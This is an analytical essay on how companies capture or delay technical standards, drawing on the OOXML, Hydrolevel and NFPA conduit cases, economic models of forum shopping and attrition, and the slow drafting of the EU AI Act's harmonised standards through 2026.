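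The Commission supported the board's decisions, but at the Copenhagen plenary its representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. If they are right, smaller groups will only partly solve the problem, and the committee also needs more newcomers who know the subject.

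## How companies influence what a standard says

A rule or standard is captured when it is steered towards the interests of those it is meant to constrain. A membership list can't show whether this has happened. A Microsoft engineer on JTC 21 may spend a whole meeting correcting errors that everyone wants corrected, and a manufacturer with one employee in the right post may decide what its competitors can sell. Someone who alleges capture should therefore be able to point to a change in the standard's text or official interpretation, trace it to an interested party, and show that disinterested experts would have chosen something else.

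It is hard to show what disinterested experts would have chosen, because usually nobody asked them. The best substitute for their judgement is a decision the same organisation made when the interested party had less control, such as an expert panel's earlier recommendation or a committee's later correction. Omissions are even harder to document, because if a company persuades a committee to leave out a requirement, the standard contains no text to trace back to the company. The known cases therefore probably underrepresent this kind of influence.

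### Setting the scope and supplying the first draft

Whoever proposes a standard usually decides its scope, since the ISO proposal form comes with an outline of the text. The scope then limits which objections count. In the US, organisations accredited by ANSI must treat a comment unrelated to the proposal under consideration as a new proposal and deal with it separately (ANSI, 2025).

A company that also supplies the first draft gains a second advantage, because its choices stay in the text unless somebody does the work of noticing them, objecting and persuading the others to change them.

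Microsoft had both advantages with Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format behind .docx, .xlsx and .pptx documents. The company wrote the specification and gave it to Ecma International, an industry association. An Ecma committee whose members included Apple, Intel and the British Library turned it into an Ecma standard. In December 2006, Ecma submitted that standard to the joint technical committee of ISO and IEC on the "fast track", which lets industry present a finished specification as a draft international standard, ready for review and a ballot (ISO, 2008). National experts therefore never wrote their own working draft.

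According to its submitters, one aim of the standard was to preserve documents that people had created over the previous two decades. That aim left almost no alternative to Microsoft's own format. The draft even required 1900 to be treated as a leap year in spreadsheets that used an older date system, because Excel wrongly did so. An expert designing a format from scratch would never have written that rule, but one who wanted old spreadsheets to keep their dates might have kept it. Even text this easy to trace to one company is therefore weak evidence of capture.

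The way the draft won approval is easier to criticise. Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008) reproduces a paper in which the heads of ISO and IEC set out the history. The draft failed its first ballot, which closed in September 2007. Only 53% of the participating members voted in favour, short of the required two-thirds, and 26% of all votes were against, just over the permitted quarter. The countries sent 3,500 comments, which raised just over 1,000 separate issues. Ecma proposed a response to each, and delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to consider them.

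South Africa's national body complained that the meeting had discussed only 67 of Ecma's 1,027 responses. At that pace, the delegates would have needed about 77 working days to discuss them all. They settled the rest by voting, which South Africa compared to writing the authors a blank cheque. The heads of ISO and IEC replied that the delegates had agreed to this method by 29 votes to none, with two abstentions, and had discussed every item that a country raised as a priority. After the meeting, countries had 30 days to change their votes. In the final count, 75% of the participating members were in favour and 14% of all votes were against.

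South Africa also complained that large multinationals could influence many national bodies and produce block votes. It was on the losing side, but its complaint is plausible because multinationals work through several national bodies in JTC 21.

### Interpreting the text after publication

Somebody has to decide what a published standard means in cases its writers did not foresee. The Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes how a manufacturer used this power against a competitor.

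ASME's boiler code, which 46 US states had adopted, required every heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. Without one, a boiler can run dry and explode. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began selling a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won an important M&M customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

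John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin worked on the letter together and worded it to get a negative answer. Another M&M vice president sent it. As was routine, ASME's staff forwarded it to Hardin as subcommittee chairman, so he answered a question he had helped to write. By treating his answer as "unofficial", Hardin avoided having to show it to the rest of the subcommittee.

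ASME sent the answer on its letterhead on 29 April 1971, signed by a staff member who had not checked it. According to the letter, a time delay would leave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. M&M's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

That conclusion did not follow from the code, which required the fuel to be off by the time the water fell to a set level. As the appeals court pointed out, an installer could mount a delayed device higher. If the water might drop an inch during the delay, the device could go an inch above the required level. In June 1972, after Hydrolevel complained, ASME's main boiler committee said in a new letter that it stood by the intent of the first one but that the code did not prohibit time delays. This is unusually good evidence of what a reader with less at stake would have concluded, even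 though James had suggested the warning at the end of the new letter.

An M&M executive described the wider practice in a 1973 memo recommending that the company keep James on. The executive credited M&M's success largely to James's skill in getting the organisations that write codes to "legislate" for M&M's products, and called this a planned strategy. The executive may have exaggerated to justify employing James, but the memo is a rare example of a company describing its own standards work as a way to gain market share.

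Hydrolevel kept losing sales after the correction and eventually sold its assets for salvage value, keeping only its lawsuit. M&M settled, and the Supreme Court held ASME liable under competition law for what its officials had done in its name.

### Packing a vote

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the National Electrical Code, which many American states and cities write into their building rules. In 1978 the manufacturer Indian Head proposed that the code permit its plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. Almost all conduit then on sale was steel. The *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* records that the NFPA panel reviewing the proposal approved the plastic product in December 1979. The decision then went to NFPA's 1980 annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present could reject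 it.

*Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) reproduces the Supreme Court's account of how steel companies opposed the proposal. They recruited 230 people to join NFPA and vote against it, and paid more than $100,000 for their membership, registration and attendance. Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders told the recruits where to sit, and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. None of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

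If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, the remaining voters favoured plastic conduit by 390 to 164, or about 70%. Together with the panel's approval, this is strong evidence that the steel companies changed the outcome. Manufacturers made up only about 6.5% of NFPA's roughly 30,000 members, so a count like the two made of JTC 21 would not have revealed the risk.

Indian Head sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, finding that Allied Tube had "subverted" NFPA's consensus process by packing the meeting. According to the Supreme Court's 1988 opinion, which upheld Allied Tube's liability, the jury also found that Allied Tube had broken none of NFPA's rules and had at least partly believed that plastic conduit was unsafe. A company can therefore capture a standards process without acting in bad faith. Allied Tube could have argued its case to the members instead of bringing its own voters.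 The Department of Justice and FTC accepted that presenting accurate technical information about a rival product's safety problems would generally be legal.

### Choosing the friendliest organisation

A company that expects trouble in one standards organisation can often go to another or help to found one. Baron and colleagues say that large computer firms turned to consortia in the 1980s because the established bodies seemed too slow and too broad for their needs. A consortium of like-minded firms agrees more easily, partly because it excludes those who would disagree. In 2019 the US Department of Justice expressed "significant concerns" that mobile operators in the GSM Association had used an unbalanced process to write a standard whose terms made it harder for customers to switch networks.

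Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole analysed this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). In their model, a sponsor wants users to adopt a technology that they can't judge themselves but a standards organisation can. Let *v* be the technology's net value to users, which may be negative, and *P* the sponsor's profit if they adopt it. Each organisation gives the sponsor's profit some weight *w*, and endorses the technology if *v* + *wP* is at least zero. An organisation with a *w* of zero considers only users' interests, while one with a higher *w* also endorses some technologies that make users worse off. Users know each organisation's *w*, and adopt a technology it endorses only if the technologies it would endorse are worth having on average.

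As an invented example, suppose *v* is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 6, and *P* is 10. An organisation that cares only about users endorses the technology if *v* is above zero, which happens 37.5% of the time. An organisation with a *w* of 0.6 endorses it if *v* is above −6, which happens 75% of the time. The technologies this second organisation endorses are worth zero to users on average, so users are just willing to follow it. With a *w* of 0.7, the average would be negative and users would ignore the endorsement. The sponsor therefore goes to the organisation with a *w* of 0.6, the friendliest one that users still believe, and has twice the chance of success it would have with an organisation that cares only about users. Half of the technologies endorsed this way leave users worse off.

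A sponsor with a weaker technology can't choose as lenient an organisation. If *v* runs from −12 to 4, users won't believe any organisation with a *w* above 0.4. The sponsor can also make concessions, such as lower licence fees, which raise *v* and reduce *P*. Lerner and Tirole's model predicts that sponsors of weaker technologies will choose stricter organisations and make more concessions.

In *The Rules of Standard-Setting Organizations* (2007), they and Benjamin Chiao tested the theory on the rules of nearly 60 organisations. As predicted, organisations that were friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them. The relationship was weaker where sponsors had few organisations to choose from. These are correlations, mostly about patent rules, so they support the theory but don't show how often forum shopping produces a bad standard.

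The model also depends on users suffering from a poor choice, which makes them wary of lenient organisations. This fits interface standards much better than safety standards. If a product harms bystanders instead, its buyer may be happy with a lenient organisation's endorsement, especially if it makes the product cheaper. Someone else, such as a regulator, insurer or court, then has to refuse to recognise that organisation. EU law does this by reserving the presumption of conformity for standards from CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

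In the model, users judge an endorsement by how strict the organisation is. OOXML shows another way for a company to avoid this constraint. The fast track let Microsoft develop its text in an industry association and then seek endorsement from ISO and IEC with less scrutiny than their ordinary process would have given it. In its appeal, South Africa similarly objected to a growing tendency to use the joint committee's procedures to get around consensus-building.

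### What the safeguards would have caught

Standards organisations have long tried to stop any one interest from controlling a committee. Baron and colleagues trace the idea to 1898, when the new International Association for Testing Materials adopted a policy of dividing its committees almost equally between producers and consumers. Under ANSI's current criteria, no interest category should make up more than one-third of a committee that approves safety standards, or a majority of one that approves other standards. A committee that doesn't meet these criteria must seek more members from the missing groups, but can keep working. ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that these rules remained in force unchanged. AARST, an accredited organisation, has adopted the one-third criterion for its own committees (*Standards Development Policies and Procedures*, 2026).

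ISO, by contrast, tells national bodies in its 2019 guidance not to use quotas, because technical fields differ too much for a general rule, though it still asks for balance. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission also had doubts, writing in 1983 that quotas seldom applied to the working groups that did the drafting, that organisations often classified people imperfectly, and that there were many other ways to skew the process.

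The one-third criterion would not have prevented any of the three cases. No committee voted on Hardin's letter, so the subcommittee's membership made no difference. At the NFPA meeting, the steel companies' 230 recruits made up about 29% of the 784 votes, less than a third even if counted as a single interest. In the OOXML case, countries held the votes, and ISO's rules don't sort countries by interest.

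The American rules on disclosure are better than JTC 21's practice. ANSI requires its accredited organisations to give interested parties, on request, the name, affiliation and interest category of every committee member. Consultants normally take the interest category of the client they represent. But an organisation has to check whether one interest has dominated the process only if an affected party complains in writing. In the Hydrolevel case, the affected party didn't learn about James's part in the letter until years later.

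Public comment would have helped Hydrolevel more than a quota. ASME later began to publish the technical questions it received along with its answers, and this turned up a few answers that needed correcting. If other engineers had seen Hardin's letter straight away, one of them could have pointed out that a device with a time delay can be mounted higher. But a correction may still come too late, because a customer who has heard that a boiler device is unsafe may not wait for the next issue.

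A duty to answer objections protects people only if the answers affect the result. Ecma answered all the issues raised about OOXML, but the delegates discussed few of the answers. At the NFPA meeting, the opponents gave no reasons, so there was nothing to answer. ISO's rule that votes against must include technical comments might have excluded the recruits' votes, although the steel companies could have supplied comments along with the instructions. The IETF's approach would probably have worked better, because a chair who looks for unanswered technical objections has no reason to consider how many people attend without raising any.

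Appeals failed in all three cases, mostly because the people who heard them looked at procedure. NFPA's board rejected Indian Head's appeal after finding that the steel companies had circumvented the rules without violating them. ASME's professional practice committee investigated the Hydrolevel affair in 1974, found that all of ASME's officials had acted properly, and never discovered that James had helped to write the question. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval of OOXML. The heads of ISO and IEC answered several of their complaints by saying that the national bodies had already judged the matter in their votes. That is a reasonable reply to a country that dislikes the result, but not to one that thinks the voting itself was the problem. ISO and IEC dismissed the appeals, and InternetNews' *ISO Dissenters Fire Back at Microsoft Decision* (2008) reports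 that six national members questioned ISO's relevance.

ANSI requires every accredited organisation to hear procedural appeals, including complaints that nobody properly considered a technical issue, but lets each organisation decide whether to hear appeals on the technical merits. ANSI has good reason not to require the latter, since an appeals panel that could rewrite a standard would give companies another place to lobby. However, this also means that a company that follows the procedure can influence the text quite freely.

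### When companies check one another

Keeping companies out would also create problems. They often know more about their products than anyone else, and standards bodies need people to do the work. ASME received between 20,000 and 30,000 questions a year about its boiler code alone, according to Justice Lewis Powell's dissent in the Hydrolevel case. Most of the answers presumably helped people build safer boilers. A committee of outsiders would have had fewer conflicts of interest, but might have taken longer to answer and made more mistakes.

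Companies also disagree with each other. EC&M's *NEC Survives ANSI Appeal* reports NFPA's explanation that members of its technical committees come from potentially competing interests and are each expected to argue for their own side. A manufacturer may want a requirement that is cheap to meet, while an insurer wants fewer claims and a buyer wants equipment that lasts. The process doesn't depend on members being impartial, because each has a reason to look for weaknesses in the others' proposals.

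The cases provide some evidence for this view. The NFPA panel, drawn from an industry that included steel conduit makers, approved a product that threatened them. OOXML failed its first ballot after many comments, and rivals that supported the OpenDocument Format had good commercial reasons to find faults in it. These disputes probably improved the final text, a benefit that counting industry members does not capture.

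Companies check one another only when their interests are opposed on the particular question. Steel conduit makers competed with one another, but all of them stood to lose from plastic conduit. Similarly, rival manufacturers may all prefer a safety requirement that they already meet, or one too vague to fail. This is a particular worry for frontier AI because only a few companies develop it. An outside competitor can oppose a proposal if it knows about it and can afford to take part, but a bystander who may be harmed years later usually can't.

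Labels such as "insurer" or "user" can hide a shared interest. Hardin worked for a boiler insurance company. According to Powell's dissent, that company and M&M, the safety-device manufacturer it might have seemed ideally suited to check, both belonged to ITT. A consultant with an undisclosed client poses the same problem. Opponents also need to be present when a decision is made, and even a perfectly balanced committee could not have corrected Hardin's letter before it went out.

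Finally, the losing side must not be able to take its proposal to a friendlier organisation and get an equally useful endorsement there. If it can, its opponents may concede points they would otherwise have fought, because they may prefer a weak standard they helped to write to a weaker one written without them.

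## Why agreement takes years

Companies improve a standard by looking for faults in each other's proposals, but this also delays it. ISO's default voting and comment periods total only 38 weeks. In the similar European procedure, a harmonised standard takes 6.1 years on average from the European Commission's request to citation in the *Official Journal*. CEN-CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) takes this figure from a Commission evaluation, to correct a claim that the average is eight years. Drafting and reaching consensus take about three of the six years, according to Product Compliance Institute's summary of the evaluation, *Results of the evaluation of the EU standardization strategy* (2025).

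### Why holding out can pay

Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets*, compared two ways for firms to settle on a common design when each prefers its own. In a committee, they negotiate before anyone commits to a design. In a market, one firm commits by building its product and hopes the other will follow. The market is faster, but both firms may commit at once to designs that don't work together. In their model, the committee is more likely to end in agreement and performs better overall, even accounting for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which firms negotiate but either can break off and commit, does better still.

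Economists often describe the slowness of committees as a war of attrition, in which each side keeps waiting, though delay hurts both, because the other may give up first. A simplified version shows how long this can last. Two firms each have a design, and neither earns anything from the technology until they agree. The firm whose design wins then gets *a*, and the one that concedes gets a smaller but still positive amount, *b*. Both discount the future at a rate *r* per year. They can't compromise or pay each other to concede.

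Suppose one firm considers waiting a little longer before it concedes. Waiting costs it *rb* per year, because it receives *b* later. But the other firm may concede in the meantime, and the firm that waited then gains *a* − *b*. If the other firm concedes at a rate of *h* per year, waiting brings an expected gain of *h*(*a* − *b*) per year. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

*h*(*a* − *b*) = *rb*, so *h* = *rb*/(*a* − *b*)

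A firm would always wait if its rival conceded at a rate above *h*, and would concede immediately if the rate were below *h*. This holds for both firms, so each concedes at rate *h* and the first concession comes at a rate of 2*h*. The expected delay is therefore 1/(2*h*), or (*a* − *b*)/(2*rb*).

With *r* = 0.1, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, each firm concedes at a rate of 0.2 per year and the expected delay is 2.5 years. About one dispute in seven lasts more than five years. The delay changes with the stakes as follows, with the discount rate still at 0.1:

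| Winner gets | Loser gets | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2 | 6 months |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 years |
| 4 | 2 | 5 years |
| 6 | 4 | 2.5 years |

In the last row, the technology is worth twice as much to both firms as in the second row, but the delay is the same. The delay depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser, as a fraction of what the loser gets.

The contest wastes everything the firms are fighting over. Each firm is always indifferent between conceding and holding out, so its expected payoff is no more than it would get by conceding at the start, which is 2. If they had tossed a coin on the first day, each firm's expected payoff would have been 2.5.

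A coin toss may pick the worse design, however. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, analysed a version in which each firm knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. Delay can then help select the better proposal, because the firm with the better one has more reason to hold out. They found that an immediate random choice can be better or worse than the war of attrition, and that a neutral outsider who breaks deadlocks can improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is better.

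The simple model suits interface standards, because incompatible products are often worth little. A safety standard may be different, because a firm can save money each year that the standard does not exist. If the saving is *s* per year, the cost of waiting falls from *rb* to *rb* − *s*, and each firm concedes at a rate of (*rb* − *s*)/(*a* − *b*). In the example with payoffs of 3 and 2, a saving of 0.1 per year doubles the expected delay to five years. At 0.2 per year, neither firm has any reason to concede. A committee writing a safety standard may therefore need an outside deadline that makes waiting expensive.

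### What happened when the internet became valuable

The model predicts that a committee will slow down as its members' commercial stakes rise. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) tested this on the IETF. Until 1991 the US National Science Foundation prohibited commercial use of the internet, and most of the IETF's early members were academic and government researchers. People from private-sector organisations made up about half of the participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001.

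Simcoe collected the 3,521 drafts submitted to IETF working groups from 1993 to 2003, and analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. They came from 249 working groups. Simcoe counted the days between each draft's first and last versions, and measured commercial stakes by the "suit-to-beard ratio", the percentage of organisations on a group's mailing list in the previous year that had .com or .net addresses.

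IETF drafts from 1993 that became standards took an average of 490 days, and those from 2001 took 1,002. But the technology also became more complicated in those years, and the IETF had more drafts to review. Simcoe therefore needed a comparison group that faced the same problems but gave companies less reason to disagree. The group was the IETF's informational and experimental documents, which go through the same process, often in the same working groups, but don't receive the IETF's endorsement. A slow chair or a difficult subject should delay these documents as much as standards, but a company has little reason to obstruct a rival's informational document.

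As the commercial share of a working group rose, its standards fell further behind this comparison group, by 7.8 days for each percentage point. The share rose by about 30 points over the period, so commercialisation added nearly eight months to a typical standard. Simcoe also compared documents within the same working group, which gave 5.4 days per point, and used a method that allowed for authors moving controversial drafts off the standards track, which gave 12.3. These estimates put the total between about five months and a year.

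The effect was largest for protocols close to the user, such as application protocols, where companies were innovating fastest. It was small or absent for routing and other basic functions, many of which the IETF had settled before companies took much interest. Standards with academic or non-profit authors also took about five months longer, relative to the comparison group, than those with only commercial authors. Simcoe suggests these authors found it harder to offer concessions because they usually worked on only one or two standards and had no patents or other projects to trade.

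An email address is a crude measure of a person's interests, and commercial participation may have risen at the same time as something else that delayed only standards. The comparison group and the alternative methods still make the result fairly convincing. Some of the delay may have been worthwhile. In Simcoe's model, designs improve while the committee argues, and the argument goes on too long only when members have a private stake in the outcome and can't easily compensate each other.

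Even if the estimate is right, rivalry explains only eight months of the 1,002 days that standards from 2001 took, which is less than a quarter. The history of the AI Act standards suggests that a committee can be slow without anyone holding out for profit.

### The AI Act standards from 2023 to 2026

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint technical committee on AI, in 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The law these standards were meant to support was still a proposal, and it could change until its final text appeared in July 2024, 14 months after the request.

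The 23-month deadline was always optimistic, because CEN and CENELEC took an average of 3.1 years just to draft a harmonised standard of their own. In April 2025 they said the standards would not be ready until 2026, as Kroet reported for Euronews in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission might offer companies temporary alternatives. In June the Commission nevertheless updated its request with a deadline of August 2025, which the drafters missed, as they had already said they would.

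On 30 September that year, ETUC reports, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new JTC 21 projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the requested standards had been through public enquiry and the working groups had dealt with the comments. In mid-October the board adopted two emergency measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026. One gave six late drafts to the small group of already active experts. The other allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard straight after a positive enquiry vote, without the usual final vote.

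CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says that in that case, JTC 21 would deal with comments in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

Leaders of several of the standards projects wrote to ask for the normal consensus process to be reinstated. They argued that handing drafts to selected experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, lists trustworthiness, datasets and bias as the main subjects of the fast-tracked drafts. People with different interests are especially likely to disagree about these subjects. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary,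 that working groups would still see each draft, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

Each measure seems tolerable alone, but together they are harder to defend. A small group writes the text, the working group sees it "for information and final comments", and the committee defers comments from the enquiry to a later version. Those final comments could then be the last chance to change a sentence before publication. National bodies could still reject the whole draft, and they would have more reason to. A country that likes most of a draft but objects to one clause can normally vote yes and ask for a change. If the committee is going to postpone all changes, only a no vote can get the clause corrected before publication.

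EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to be finished. It covers the procedures and records a company uses to make sure its AI systems meet the Act. The working group agreed on its draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, while the board was still meeting. The enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that a formal approval vote ended on 11 June, so CEN and CENELEC apparently did not use the shortcut for this standard. They adopted it on 12 July, and the Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

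The wording of EN 18286 also changed after the draft went out. The final scope adds a sentence explaining that the standard is mainly for organisations that supply high-risk systems, and no longer mentions improvement of the quality management system. These changes are modest and may not have come from enquiry comments, but they would have had to wait for the next version if JTC 21 had used the shortcut.

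Citation gives companies a presumption of conformity for the Act's quality management rules, in Article 17. It doesn't help them show that a system's data are suitable or that its security is adequate. Those subjects belong to other standards, all of which were still in development in October 2026. ETUC described the position of the main drafts in December 2025:

| Subject | Position in December 2025 |
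|---|---|
| Risk management | Working group reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider points |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry planned for 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry planned for 11 February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry planned for February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Drafting team rewriting the text after a Commission review |
| Datasets | Working draft expected by early 2026 |
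| Bias | Working draft expected by early 2026 |

A 2026 information sheet from Luxembourg's government portal, Portail Qualité, still lists as drafts the risk management standard and the first part of the trustworthiness framework, which covers logging, transparency and oversight. The sheet also lists 18 published JTC 21 standards, but that count overstates progress because it includes technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, and only EN 18286 is cited under the Act.

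The law's deadlines had to move as well. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. A company that wanted to avoid the rules would then have gained from every month of disagreement on the committee. The amended Act sets fixed dates instead. Rules for systems in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

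The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules by at least 16 months. Parliament and the Council said they did this because the standards were delayed and because member states had been late in setting up the authorities and assessment systems the Act requires. The amendment appeared in the *Official Journal* on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. Companies that had prepared for August were ready earlier than they needed to be, and the people the rules protect have to wait longer for that protection.

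### Where the time went

For EN 18286, about 41 months passed between the Commission's request and its citation of the standard. About 29 of those months, or 70%, passed before the working group agreed on a draft and the national bodies received it for enquiry. The enquiry, revision and final vote took another nine months, and the Commission cited the standard three months after it was adopted.

The shorter procedure could have saved no more than the time between the end of the enquiry and the end of the final vote, which was less than five months. Publishing straight after the enquiry would also have meant that nobody dealt with the comments first. Most of the delay came earlier, in the working group.

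The same working group also writes the risk management standard, under the same procedures and probably with many of the same people. It finished the quality management standard but not this one, so the subject itself must account for much of the difference. For quality management, the drafters could build on ISO 9001, a general standard that companies have used for decades, and on ISO/IEC 42001, though ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet all the Act's requirements. Annexes to the enquiry draft match its clauses to both. The risk management standard has to cover harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and committees that write product standards have much less experience with fundamental rights.

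Adam Leon Smith, who built a public tracker of the AI Act standards, writes that the Commission is asking for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". Slides in a Council of the EU document also describe the standards as the first of their kind. When companies don't already agree on good practice, a committee can't simply write it down. Its members have to work out what to require, and even experts with no commercial stake in the answer may disagree for a long time.

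Scope adds to the work because JTC 21 has 35 standards in development, many of them outside the Commission's request, and they compete for the same experts. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* warns that some people overstate the number of standards that support the Act, giving figures as high as 40. The requested standards also depend on one another. For example, the enquiry draft of EN 18286 referred readers to the risk management standard for more on fundamental rights when that standard was still a working draft. A task group now looks for gaps, overlaps and conflicting terms, which takes more time from people who are already busy.

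The labour shortage is noticeable, but its size is harder to measure. The Council slides report that many of the experts were new to writing standards, and Commission officials have attributed the delays largely to a lack of technical expertise. ETUC's December newsletter noted that the draft on datasets needed more contributions. Most experts can take part only if an employer is willing to lend them, and a new deadline doesn't make employers more willing.

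It's harder to say how much of the delay came from disagreement. The 400 requests on risk management show that many points remained in dispute, but they could have come from companies protecting their products or from engineers correcting mistakes. Simcoe could separate strategic delay from ordinary delay because the IETF publishes its drafts and emails. JTC 21's working documents are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the study there. Honest disagreement probably accounts for more of the delay on such novel subjects than it did for internet protocols, and it doesn't respond to the same remedies as strategic delay. A neutral outsider can save time by breaking a deadlock between two workable designs, but may choose badly when the options are two untested ways to measure bias.

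Legal review also caused some of the delay. The cybersecurity group shared its draft with the Commission in late 2025, expecting to send it to enquiry. The Commission found so many problems with the draft's suitability as a harmonised standard that the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. The Commission now assesses all the requested standards before enquiry, so drafts may reach enquiry later but should need fewer legal corrections afterwards. This may help explain why EN 18286 took only three months from adoption to citation, while the average for all harmonised standards was 1.2 years from publication to citation.

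I think the lack of settled practice caused most of the programme's delay, followed by the programme's size and the shortage of people able to write the standards. Legal review mattered a great deal for cybersecurity and less for quality management. The delay also looks worse than it is because the deadline was unrealistic. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first AI standard, EN 18286, about 38 months after the request, close to their average drafting time of 3.1 years.

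### Cement and radio equipment

Standards for older technologies have also been delayed. According to Smith, the revision of the European cement standard, EN 197-1, has dragged on for more than a decade, and the industry has had to look for alternatives. Builders understand cement far better than anyone understands AI, so a lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause of that delay. Even after a committee settles a difficult technical question, it may face years of work before companies can use the result.

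EU law imposed cybersecurity requirements on some radio equipment before any harmonised standard covered them. Manufacturers that follow a harmonised standard can often assess their own products. Until the Commission accepted one, EN 18031, in 2025, nearly all manufacturers of this equipment had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government authorises to check products.

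In the war-of-attrition model, a legal deadline shortens a dispute only if it makes waiting worse for the people who are holding out. In this example, the deadline makes delay expensive for manufacturers, but not necessarily for everyone on the committee. A large company that can afford an outside assessment may even gain from delay if its smaller competitors can't, and the notified bodies earn money from the assessments.

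### From six years to four

On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012. It wants to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and clarify when it can use common specifications, a backup for when a standard is not ready. Companies could use interim results to help show that they comply with the law. Standards organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI could also contribute. Businesses would save €300 million a year in total, according to Bonini's *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento* (2026).

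The reform has to save about two years. Of the old average of 6.1 years, 1.2 years came after publication. CEN and CENELEC took 0.3 years to offer standards to the Commission, which they did in quarterly batches, and the Commission took another 0.9 years to cite them. CEN and CENELEC now offer each standard as soon as they publish it, and the Commission's part fell to 0.7 years in 2026. Together these changes save about half a year without reducing technical scrutiny. The remaining year and a half has to come from further cuts to the Commission's procedures or from the time committees spend writing and reviewing.

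Common specifications might shorten deadlocks, but their effect depends on what companies expect from them. Suppose the Commission promises the two firms with payoffs of 3 and 2 that it will pick one of their designs at random after two years. Waiting is then worth about 2.05 to each firm today, slightly more than the 2 it would get by conceding, so neither concedes and the dispute lasts the full two years. If the Commission's fallback is instead worth only 1 to each firm, both would rather concede than reach the deadline, and one of them has good reason to give way first. A common specification therefore works best as a threat when all the companies dislike it. But if they dislike it because it is badly written, and they still fail to agree, everyone is left with a bad specification.

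Letting other organisations contribute could bring in expertise that the traditional committees lack. Writing for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, partly because it would help open-source communities take part. The proposal could also weaken a protection against forum shopping, since only standards from CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can currently give a presumption of conformity. The size of this effect depends on which organisations the EU lets in and what it lets them write.

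EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), an article sponsored by the small-business association SMEunited, warns that the proposal could reduce small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation. The Commission plans to widen small firms' participation and add transparency rules, but shorter deadlines could undermine both because small firms and charities have little staff time to review drafts.

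Companies may also build products around an interim text that the committee later finds to be wrong, which would give them a good commercial reason to oppose the correction. The 2025 emergency measures carry the same risk because they allow a standard to be published before comments are dealt with. If JTC 21 took the average of 3.1 years to prepare a new version, a mistake pointed out during the enquiry could remain in the published standard for that long. If the Commission had cited the standard, products built to the mistaken text would also keep their presumption of conformity.

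## Writing standards before a technology settles

The AI Act standards were late mainly because companies had no settled practice for a committee to write down. A committee can wait until practice settles, but people meanwhile use the technology without the protection a standard might give. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it is now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Once the harms are clear, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In 1908, for example, manufacturers could easily have redesigned the car, but nobody could have predicted how much it would pollute the air.

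*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that early knowledge about a new technology is hard to get because the design keeps changing and many of its effects appear only after people start using it widely.

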